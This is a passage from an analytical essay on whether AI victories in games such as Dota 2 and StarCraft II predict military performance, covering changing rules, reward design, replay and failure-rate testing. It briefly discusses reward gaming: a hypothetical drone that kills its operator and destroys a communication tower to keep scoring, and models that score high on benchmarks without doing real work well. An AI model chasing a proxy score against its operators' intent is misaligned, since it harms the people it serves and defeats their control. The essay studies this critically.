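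Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is a plausible example of a deception that fit no existing category. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, recounts that Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Russian guards knew what tractor-trailers and drones were, but evidently did not expect one to be used to launch the other. Since the trick fooled people, it does not show that people are better than machines at anticipating new deceptions. People may recover faster, because an officer can simply tell every guard to search the trailers.

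### OpenAI Five in a changing game

OpenAI Five shows what it takes for a trained network to recover when its game changes. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released new versions of the game during the ten months of training, and OpenAI's engineers kept adding features they had left out at the start.

OpenAI's finished system played a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which cut the number of ways to fill two teams of five from about 22 quadrillion to 4,900,896. OpenAI also removed four items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the added technical complexity. Two of them, the Illusion Rune and Manta Style, create copies of a hero that can mislead an opponent, so the system beat the world champions at a version of the game with less deception.

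The small number of heroes is a less serious limitation than it seems. In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a system on 80 heroes, and it learned only about 20% more slowly than one trained on 17. They measured only the early part of training, so the gap could widen later. Still, the result suggests that a network can handle a lot of variety if its developers train it on that variety.

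New features were harder to add because a neural network has a fixed number of inputs, each with its own meaning, and a new item needs inputs that do not exist yet. The usual solution is to build a larger network and train it from scratch. OpenAI instead used a set of methods it called *surgery*, which enlarge a trained network without changing how it plays.

In the simplest case, a layer of the network multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of learned weights $W$. To add new inputs, the engineers widen the table with zeros:

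$$\hat{y} = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

Suppose a layer scores an attack as twice the hero's health plus its gold. Surgery adds a third term, which is zero times the time until a bonus appears on the map. The score doesn't change, so the policy plays just as well as before. Further training then raises or lowers the zero if the new information helps to win games.

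Adding units inside the network works similarly. The engineers gave each new unit random incoming weights, so that the units would not all learn the same thing, and outgoing weights of zero, so that the units did not affect the next layer at first. This exact method did not work when OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, which feeds its outputs back into itself, so the engineers used random weights small enough not to harm the play.

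After surgery, OpenAI let the system play for several hours without learning, and where possible introduced new rules gradually, from 0% of training games to 100%. It learned to do this from a failure with "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script had controlled buyback. When OpenAI suddenly gave the network control, the network used it badly, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to a game in which everyone misused buyback.

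OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five in ten months. The last major one, on 5 April 2019, moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against OG. It added about 6,800 parameters to a network of 158 million. OpenAI Five won, so it could adapt to a moderate rule change in about a week.

All these changes seem to have held OpenAI Five back, however, perhaps because it kept habits from older versions of the game. After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing power and beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of their games. But Rerun also had better training settings, which the engineers had worked out over the previous ten months, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the changing rules.

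Surgery also depended on Valve telling the engineers what had changed, and on their having a working copy of the new game for training. An army that meets a new weapon may have only some wreckage and a few recordings.

### The audience's heroes

The exhibition match that Scharre cites as evidence of brittleness took place on 5 August 2018, eight months before the match with OG. The opponents were five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. It lost the third, playing heroes the audience had chosen, after nearly 36 minutes.

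The rules had not changed, though. The system could play 18 of the game's 115 heroes at the time, according to VentureBeat, so its engineers had trained it on every hero the audience could choose. One of the network's outputs estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the third game, which the system lost, compared with 95% and 76.2% before the first two.

The team may therefore have lost because its heroes were so weak that anyone would have lost with them, or because, as Scharre believes, the policy lacked a style of play that suited them. To find out which, OpenAI would have needed skilled humans to play the same heroes against the same opponents, and it reported no such game. In either case, the policy faced a poor position in a familiar game, which is a much milder test than facing an unfamiliar weapon.

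Later that month the system lost two more games, both to top professionals. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) notes that these opponents were significantly better, that a third party had supplied the line-ups, and that OpenAI had removed its last major restriction on the rules. Berner and colleagues' log records one rule change on 18 August, days before the games, when the game switched to a single courier, the unit that carries items to the heroes. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the new rules contributed to the losses.

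### From games to wargames

Professional wargames lie between Dota 2 and war. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), written for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, compares the features of professional wargames with those of well-known games. The wargames include Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations and Flashpoint Campaigns, two commercial simulations detailed enough for professional use. The table lists the features that matter most here.

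| Feature | Go | StarCraft II and Dota 2 | Professional wargames |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the enemy | Complete | Whatever friendly units can see | Whatever friendly units can see, or only their reports |
| Chance | None | Some | Affects both combat and detection |
| Starting position | Always the same | Varies with the map, races or heroes | Varies with the scenario |
| The two sides | Same pieces, same aim | Different units, same aim | Different units, positions and aims |
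| Result | Win or loss | Win or loss | Usually a points scale |
| Aim during play | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |

Goodman and colleagues found that StarCraft II and Dota 2 resemble wargames much more than Go does. They still concluded that deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the famous systems for all three games, was unsuitable for completely unseen scenarios. Adding a new type of unit, or changing the strength of an old one, could require more training.

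In two research competitions that test programs on maps they have not seen before, the winners mostly relied on search, as AlphaGo did during its matches, and used little reinforcement learning. A program that searches through a copy of the game can adapt to new rules as soon as somebody updates that copy, but that person has to know the new rules first.

The assessment dates from 2020, and newer systems such as SIMA 2 may cope better with unseen scenarios. The comparison also does not extend to war itself. A wargame's designers decide which units exist and what they can do, although a human umpire can adjust the state of play. A system that mastered every wargame in the table would still not have encountered a weapon the designers had not imagined.

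### Physics does not change sides

The objection is much weaker when a task depends mainly on physics. Air flows over a wing the same way in wartime as in peacetime. Engineers can therefore measure the effects of a turn and build them into a simulator, and policies trained in simulators now fly real aircraft.

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in April 2024 that AI pilots had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the last month, it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. The Swedish aircraft maker Saab announced in June 2025 that an AI agent from the German company Helsing had flown Saab's Gripen E fighter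 in trials of combat beyond visual range.

Drone racing gives clearer results. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described a small racing drone called Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained its policy in simulation, flew the real drone to measure where the simulator was wrong, and corrected the simulator before training further. Swift then raced three human champions around a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

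These flights show that skill learned on a computer can carry over to the real world. But the physics was stable in all of them, and in the races the course was too. Swift's designers acknowledged that its vision system relied on surroundings looking as they had in training, and that Swift, unlike a human pilot, had not learned to recover from a crash. In combat, the result of an action also depends on the enemy's equipment, which can change while the physics stays the same. A manoeuvre that would catch a slower drone fell short against Russia's jet-powered Geran-5.

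DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero learned something like the rules of a game by itself. The AlphaGo programs had searched with a perfect copy of the rules of Go, whereas MuZero learned its own model of what follows from each move and searched with that. Goodman and colleagues explain that the model predicts only what the search needs, namely the reward, the likely good moves and the chance of winning, rather than the whole board or screen. MuZero matched or beat the best earlier programs at Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and a set of Atari video games.

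In the board games, DeepMind still gave MuZero the legal moves for the current position, so it had to learn only the consequences of actions. The Atari games are better evidence of learning from nothing, because MuZero received only the picture on the screen, with no information about what a ghost or a spaceship was. But the rules stayed fixed, and MuZero learned them from an enormous number of games. Goodman and colleagues estimate that one training run for the board games cost about $288,000, with a thousand specialised chips generating practice games. MuZero therefore shows that a machine can learn unknown rules if they stay fixed for long enough, but an enemy with a new device has every reason to use it before anyone can learn about it.

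### Consequences for the four claims

The performance claim is strongest for tasks such as flying an interceptor, where the outcome depends heavily on physics and the targets are of known types. It is weaker for commanding a campaign, where the enemy can introduce new kinds of objects. Even for interceptors, OpenAI's experience suggests that the side with the better policy may lose to the side that notices changes and retrains sooner. Winning a fixed game doesn't show how quickly a side can do this.

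Fixed rules also limit what the games can show about novelty. A policy like AlphaGo's chooses from a list of permitted moves, so it can surprise people only by using those moves in new ways. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, for example, was unexpected but legal. Launching drones from lorries was a different kind of invention, because a policy could try it in a simulator only if the simulator already included lorries that can launch drones. A machine can sometimes still win after the rules change. Eurisko, a program that designed odd but winning fleets for a space-battle tournament in 1981, won again the next year under revised rules, though the organisers published the revisions. A general-purpose language model can propose an action that nobody has listed in advance, but somebody still has to find out whether it would work.

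The brittleness claim becomes stronger and more precise. OpenAI Five coped with random variations in its heroes and with several new versions of its game. The danger comes instead from changes that the developers neither included in training nor learned about in time to retrain the system. The kind of deception Geist describes aims to produce such changes.

Each side's weapon may have to respond to an enemy weapon unlike anything in its training. Developers keep their weapon's behaviour secret, so the enemy's engineers cannot put an accurate copy of it into their simulator. This makes it more likely that neither side will foresee what happens when the weapons meet. The result need not be dangerous, since a drone that fails to recognise its opponent may fly past it.

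## Does it matter that a game defines winning?

Even with a simulator that reproduced every rule of a war, a learning system would still need a reward, and somebody would have to choose it. The companies that make StarCraft II and Dota 2 had already defined winning, so DeepMind and OpenAI could add whatever scoring they liked and then check whether it helped their systems win.

### How the designers set the reward

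A clear definition of victory was not enough to teach AlphaStar the game. Vinyals and colleagues gave it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and trained it to win as often as possible against a mixture of opponents. But a player takes thousands of actions in a game, and the final result gives little indication of which ones mattered. The DeepMind team therefore added smaller rewards for following a strategy from a human game, for example by building the same first twenty structures and units in the same order. The team also penalised AlphaStar for straying far from human play. In a simplified experiment on one map, a version trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for a version that used human data in all these ways.

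OpenAI's engineers wrote a much longer list for OpenAI Five, which Berner and colleagues set out in an appendix. Every hero received 5 points when the team won. A hero lost 1 point for dying, and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience. Killing an enemy hero brings so much of both that the engineers deducted 0.6 points per kill to compensate. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, the killer earns

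$$300 \times 0.006 + 200 \times 0.002 - 0.6 = 1.6$$

The engineers then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes. If the dead hero loses 1 point and nothing else happens, that average is −0.2, and subtracting it raises the killer's reward to 1.8. This made the rewards zero-sum, which suits Dota 2 because only one team can win. In a war, zero-sum rewards could not represent outcomes that both sides want to avoid.

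All these points were hints about how to win. The engineers chose them at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. In a small experiment, they trained a version rewarded only for the result of the game. It learned much more slowly and seemed weaker early in a game, but it still consistently beat a program that OpenAI had written by hand. The engineers could make this comparison because every game ended with an undisputed winner.

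### Aims that conflict and change

A staff officer could draw up a similar list for a battle, with points for ground taken, soldiers kept alive and ammunition saved. Someone would have to weight each item, which means deciding, for example, how many soldiers' lives capturing a bridge is worth.

Some outcomes are even harder to score. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers points out that no fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question. A lawful strike might split a coalition or alienate local people who had been supplying intelligence.

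Aims can also change during a war, and the outcome may not be clear until long afterwards. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, recalls that American air power helped local fighters topple the Taliban in 2001. A score taken then would have recorded a victory. The United States then spent twenty years trying to keep a new government in power. After the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the outcome a "strategic defeat". By comparison, OpenAI tested long-term planning by checking whether its system could learn from rewards six to twelve minutes ahead.

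A numerical score can mislead even in the short run. Arquilla, an American defence analyst who is generally sceptical of strategic bombing, accepts that the 78-day air campaign against Serbia in 1999 helped persuade Slobodan Milosevic to withdraw his troops from Kosovo. Yet it did negligible damage to the Serbian ground forces, which had hidden. The campaign would have looked like a failure if judged by vehicles destroyed.

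### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech have a useful way to describe what the games leave out. According to Georgia Tech's account of their work, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means working out what is true or what will happen. *Judgment* means deciding how best to act in line with one's goals and values. In the usual mathematics of decisions, a person with several possible actions $a$ should choose the one that makes this sum largest:

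$$\sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid a)$ is the predicted probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is a judgment of how good that outcome is.

The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 point. A wedding guest for whom getting wet is a loss of 10 points would lose 3 points on average without an umbrella, so the guest should take one. A swimmer for whom getting wet is a loss of only 2 points would lose 0.6 on average, so the swimmer should leave it at home. Both have the same forecast, and improving it cannot determine how much either of them minds getting wet.

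In a game, the rules and the designers supply $u$ before training starts. The famous victories are therefore evidence that a machine can predict and act very well once people have supplied the judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, so armies that rely on AI will depend more on people. Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have profited from AI partly because they decided carefully what to predict and how to use the predictions. Lindsay warns in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that this success may be a poor guide to combat. Companies operate under the rule of law and have a steady supply of cases for training their systems, whereas wars are rare and lawless.

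Engineers could try to teach a machine judgment by asking people to compare outcomes and training a network to predict which they would prefer. Vinyals and colleagues mention this approach as related to their own. It avoids having to set by hand how much each consideration counts. But the network can learn only the preferences of the people asked, about the kinds of outcome they were shown. If those people disagree, somebody still has to decide whose answers to use.

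### Nine drones out of ten

A badly chosen reward can make a system worse at its job even when it predicts perfectly. Suppose ten drones are flying towards a power station, and the defence system earns one point for each drone it destroys. It can jam their navigation from far away, which turns all ten back, or let them come close and shoot, which destroys nine while the tenth hits the power station. Jamming scores 0 and shooting scores 9, so training will favour shooting, even though only jamming protects the power station.

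An obvious repair is to deduct points for each hit on the site, but the size of the deduction matters.

| Scoring rule | Jam all ten | Let them approach |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per drone destroyed | 0 | 9 |
| +1 per drone destroyed, −5 per hit | 0 | 4 |
| +1 per drone destroyed, −20 per hit | 0 | −11 |
| +1 per drone no longer on its way, −20 per hit | 10 | −10 |

With a deduction of 5, the system still learns to let the drones approach. Only a deduction above 9 changes this, and a larger raid would raise that threshold.

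The rule in the last row is safer. Every drone eventually stops being on its way, whether the defender jams it, shoots it down or fails to stop it, so both tactics earn the same ten points. Any deduction for a hit, however small, then makes jamming the better choice. Mathematicians have proved that hints of this general form, called *potential-based shaping*, do not change which policy is best. Berner and colleagues loosely based OpenAI Five's rewards on this method but acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover their version.

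Safe hints still require someone to state the aim correctly, and "protect the power station" may not do that. The jammed drones could fall on a block of flats, as some drones knocked off course over Kyiv reportedly do. Jamming would then sometimes be the worse choice, depending on how the defender weighs the flats against the power station.

The share of drones destroyed can be a misleading measure of a defence's success. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, estimates that Iran's strategy of mass attacks in its 2026 war with the United States would still have been viable if only 10 to 20% of its drones had survived. A defence that shot down nine in ten could therefore still be losing. Iran launched more than 4,400 drone attacks before the ceasefire, so even a tenth of them would be more than 440 attacks.

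### Body counts and target counts

People make the same mistake without AI. In Vietnam, American commanders had no moving front line to show them who was winning, so they relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. Officers whose careers depended on high counts had a reason to exaggerate them and to report dead civilians as enemy fighters. But even an accurate count would not have shown who was winning, because North Vietnam was willing to replace its losses for longer than the United States was willing to fight.

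Arquilla sees something similar in what he calls the US Air Force's obsession with tempo in the 2026 Iran war. The Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. In the opening weeks of the war, it hit around 500 a day. Arquilla calculates that this left just under three minutes for each target, but that would be true only if one person considered them in turn around the clock. Teams working in parallel could have spent longer on each. Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the British defence research institute RUSI, also thought the faster tempo put commanders under pressure, according to RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

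By 9 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to official figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. On the first day they hit a school, where Arquilla reports that 150 people died, 120 of them children. He attributes the strike to an AI system's use of old data that nobody checked. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays a New York Times report that military investigators instead blamed human error, because an intelligence agency had not updated the coordinates. The strike is therefore doubtful evidence against AI, but it is better evidence against counting targets as a measure of success, since the school would have added one to the total like any other building.

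The danger is that an engineer who needs a reward for training a system will choose whatever number the organisation already collects, though nobody has shown that the Air Force trained a system to maximise the number of strikes. Many people in Vietnam noticed that the body count was misleading, but a policy trained with that count as its reward would have no other standard that could reveal the problem.

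### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story about a military AI maximizing the wrong score is hypothetical. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone that earned points for destroying targets and killed the operator who kept calling off its strikes. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the story and the correction. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the society's full statement, which calls the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation.

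The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained drone would do. As a thought experiment, it fairly shows that forbidding bad actions one at a time leaves the incentive for them in place. But the incentive comes from an odd reward scheme, which gave the imaginary drone points even for destroying targets that the operator had told it to spare. If it earned points only for approved strikes, it would gain nothing by destroying the tower, though it might gain by making doubtful targets look convincing to the operator.

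### High scores and useful work

AI models can top an index of benchmark results and still fall short of what people want in office work. Epoch AI, an American research group, gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met that standard, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own benchmark index.

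*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders of an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper gives some reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that even benchmarks designed to resemble paid work use well-defined, self-contained tasks. High scores on these benchmarks usually go with real usefulness, but do not mean that a model can do the whole job.

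None of Epoch's tasks involved combat, so these results don't measure the gap in war. There are reasons to expect it to be larger. Epoch's staff knew what good work looked like and could grade each answer by hand within days. A commander may have to wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and meanwhile the enemy will be trying to make it fail.

### Tasks with a good score

Many military tasks are much easier to score than a war. An interceptor either hits its target or misses, and its sensors may show by how much. Engineers can use that distance as a reward when training an AI, just as they can use lap times in drone racing. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Arquilla is enthusiastic about AI that predicts when aircraft will need repairs, and engineers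 can soon check those predictions against the aircraft's actual condition.

In these cases, people have already decided that the approaching object is hostile and worth destroying. Whether a score is good enough also depends on how much the system controls. One point per drone destroyed is a sensible reward for an interceptor that can only steer. The same reward becomes harmful if the system also controls the jammers and decides how close the drones may come, because it can then raise its score by giving up a better defence. An army that gradually lets the interceptor make more decisions could therefore make the reward harmful without changing it.

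An ill-defined reward, like changing rules, weakens the performance claim much more for command than for interception. Being good at maximising a number helps only if the number is the right one. If it is wrong, a more capable system will be better at finding unintended ways to raise it. This makes unintended behaviour more likely in war than we would expect from the games, even if the weapon works exactly as its engineers built it.

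Opposing armies would also write their rewards separately, and nobody would subtract one side's reward from the other's, as OpenAI did. For example, an attacker might reward its system for each missile the defender fires, while the defender rewards its own for each drone destroyed. If the attacker sends cheap decoy drones and the defender shoots them all down, both scores rise, and the defender's engineers may not notice a problem until the missiles run out.

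## Does it matter that a game can be replayed?

DeepMind and OpenAI could start a new game whenever one ended, and they did so on a scale that no army could match with real forces. To develop AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve policies in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips. They saved copies along the way, creating a league of almost 900 players. AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.5% of human players after 27 days and in the top 0.15% after all 44.

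OpenAI Five took longer to train. Berner and colleagues report 180 days of training, spread over ten months because the engineers sometimes restarted the run or went back to an earlier version. The training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or nearly $7 \times 10^{22}$ calculations. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI Five played 10.7 years of game time against people in four days in April 2019, roughly what it generated in 12 minutes of self-play. GamesBeat also reports 180 years of self-play a day, which would be only 1.5 years in 12 minutes. Counting each of the five heroes' time separately would raise that to 7.5 years, so different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Even at 180 years a day, the system would have played 10.7 years in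 about an hour and a half.

### Finding out which move mattered

The systems needed this much practice because they could learn little from a single result about the actions that led to it. Suppose the chaser on the five-by-five board has ten turns left and can step left or up. If it steps left and catches the runner, stepping up might have worked too. But if the program can put both pieces back on the same squares, it can play 1,000 games after each move. Say the chaser wins 62% of the games after stepping left and 54% after stepping up. Only the first move differed systematically, so the 8-point gap measures its effect. With 20 games for each move, luck alone would often produce a gap that large.

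Engineers call the effect of an action its *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average result from that state when the policy chooses as usual. If the chaser steps left half the time and up half the time, $V(s)$ is 58%, and stepping left has an advantage of 4 points.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played so many games that similar positions kept recurring, so a network could learn to estimate $V(s)$ without returning to exact positions in the middle of a game. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar's estimator information from both sides of the map, but only during training. In a simplified experiment, a version trained with this information won 82% of its games against fixed opponents, while a version trained without it won 22%. To copy the method, an army would need a record of what the enemy had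 and was doing at every moment of a battle.

Other systems restart from a chosen position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves from each one, and compares the results.

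Sometimes a system cannot learn unless its designers control where the game starts. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base. The bases are normally at least 17 steps apart. An untrained program moving at random almost never gets that far, so it has hardly any wins to learn from. The researchers therefore began with the bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance each time the program won at least 60% of test games against a random player. An air force can do something similar by starting an interceptor close to a practice target, but nobody can do this with a nuclear crisis.

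Replay also lets an AI try bad ideas without lasting losses, which matters for the novelty claim. Cheap drones let an army try some unfamiliar tactics in the real world, but a navy cannot repeatedly lose its fleet to find a better way of using it.

### Lindsay on the institutions behind AI

Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI works because peaceful institutions support it. A ride-sharing company can automate route-finding because it has standardised maps and data on many earlier trips. Technical standards and agreements keep such data comparable from year to year, and stable rules make people's behaviour easier to predict.

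War lacks much of this. It tends to break out where no government has authority over both sides, so each can lie, cheat and break agreements. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is itself a sign of unpredictability, because if both sides had known how strong and how determined the other was, they could have made a deal instead of fighting.

Lindsay then compares war with eight conditions for machine learning that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. One is a large set of examples that pair a situation with the right answer, but every war is full of episodes that happen only once. Another is that the thing being learned should not change quickly. Lindsay finds this ironic because people expect AI to speed up war, and a faster war would make the AI's training out of date sooner.

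Some of the eight conditions are now outdated. One was that the task should need no special dexterity, but the racing drone Swift has since beaten human champions. Another excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning and varied background knowledge, but AI systems now write mathematical proofs of that kind. The conditions about examples and change have held up better because they concern the experience available to a machine rather than what it can do with that experience.

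Lindsay accepts that ranges and exercises can supply data for some tactical tasks, and that doctrine and routine make parts of war repeatable. But he expects military AI to work best in tasks that resemble civilian office work, such as logistics and personnel. He also expects enemies to shift the fighting to places and methods the AI was not trained for.

### Combat data from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more training data than Lindsay's argument would suggest. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. The ministry used them to train a system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not give a false-alarm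 rate or explain how it counted the targets the system missed.

Another platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, offers ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. According to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it, and one of their main aims is to build better interceptors. The ministry says one developer's technology can automate 95% of an interception.

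Ukraine's allies also want the data. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany in April 2026 and signed an agreement with Britain in August. British companies have to work inside a secure system and cannot download the images, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine also delays releasing data to protect soldiers who are still fighting, so the companies train on slightly older data.

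Russia's defence ministry announced a similar service on 12 October 2026, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It gives developers prepared footage of drone attacks and a single classification scheme for labelling it. More than 40 organisations have connected to the service.

This counts against the idea that war destroys the conditions for AI, at least in a long war with cameras on thousands of drones. But it also supports part of Lindsay's argument. Footage became useful for training once ministries in two states at war had created shared labels, databases and rules of access, which are the kind of institutions he says AI needs.

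These datasets are still a poor substitute for replay. A system can learn what a tank looks like from labelled images. A video can also show what happened when a pilot dived at the tank from the left, but not what would have happened if the pilot had dived from the right. The attacking drone's own camera usually stops at the moment of impact, so somebody else has to film the result. If crews also recorded their control inputs, a network could learn to imitate the crews. AlphaStar reached a good human level by imitation, but it needed practice games to reach Grandmaster.

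There is also little drone footage compared with the amount of play a game-playing AI can generate. OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, had collected 2 million hours (228 years) since 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. OpenAI Five, which played 180 years of games a day, would have played that much in about 30 hours.

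Combat footage also goes out of date. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that the innovation cycle at the front lasts months, or sometimes weeks. If an enemy changed its drones every six weeks, a training run as long as AlphaStar's that began with one change would finish just after the next. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition models need constant new data because enemies keep improving their evasion.

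Even so, the data are good enough for some useful weapons. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This supports the performance claim for narrow tasks that crews repeat every day. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering using the same data for "decision support" in command as well as for target identification. The estimate is weaker support for that use, because pictures of artillery do not show what a commander knew or which other plans were available.

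### Thirty thousand clean encounters

Replay is also how developers find out how often a system goes wrong. Suppose interceptors from two opposing armies have met $n$ times without a dangerous event, such as an attack on a passing airliner. The event may still be possible. If it has probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

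$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Clean encounters | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a dangerous event every ten days on average if the two armies' drones met 1,000 times a day. If one such event happened during the trials, the testers would need about 47,000 encounters to support the same bound.

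OpenAI's public matches show how hard it is to rule out rare failures by testing, even in a game. If a failure never occurred in the 7,257 games, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 2,400 games. Berner and colleagues note that human players abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won. Excluding those games, the bound for a failure that could occur only at the end of a game is closer to 1 in 1,400.

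Testers of opposing weapons would have to meet stricter conditions. The encounters must involve the real opposing system, and 30,000 flights in the same clear weather are not 30,000 independent trials. A significant software update on either side restarts the count. If such updates came every four weeks, the testers would need more than 1,000 encounters a day to reach 30,000 before the next one.

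No enemy is likely to help replay an encounter between autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of these weapons close together during a political crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because it could be destroyed if it waits. One might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and open fire, and the other would respond. Altmann and Sauer argue that such interactions "could not be tested or trained for beforehand", and that nobody can work out every possible outcome in advance.

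In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Lindsay recounts that Parnas resigned from one of the project's advisory panels. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when programmers correct it in the field, which sometimes meant flying to navy ships by helicopter. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this.

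Altmann and Sauer's claim is too strong for a war already under way. Ukrainian interceptors meet Russian drones night after night, and engineers have time to improve the interceptors between raids. Engineers may also recover enemy software, as investigators did from the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia. If they can get it to run, they can test their own weapon against it thousands of times, at least until the enemy changes it. But engineers can do neither before two armies' weapons first meet in a crisis, when a mistake could start a war.

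### Practice without a war

The obvious reply is that simulators can run encounters with very little time or expense. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run up to 42.8 million turns a second on a single graphics chip. At that speed, it could get through 30,000 games of 2,048 turns in about a second and a half, not counting the time the policies need to choose their moves.

Straka and colleagues could also check that their simulator was right. They replayed 10,000 real games in it, and every square matched the original on every turn. Engineers who simulate a meeting between two hostile swarms have no such games to compare. Their trials put a bound on $p_{\text{sim}}$, the rate of dangerous events in the simulator, but the rate in war is

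$$p_{\text{war}} = p_{\text{sim}} + e$$

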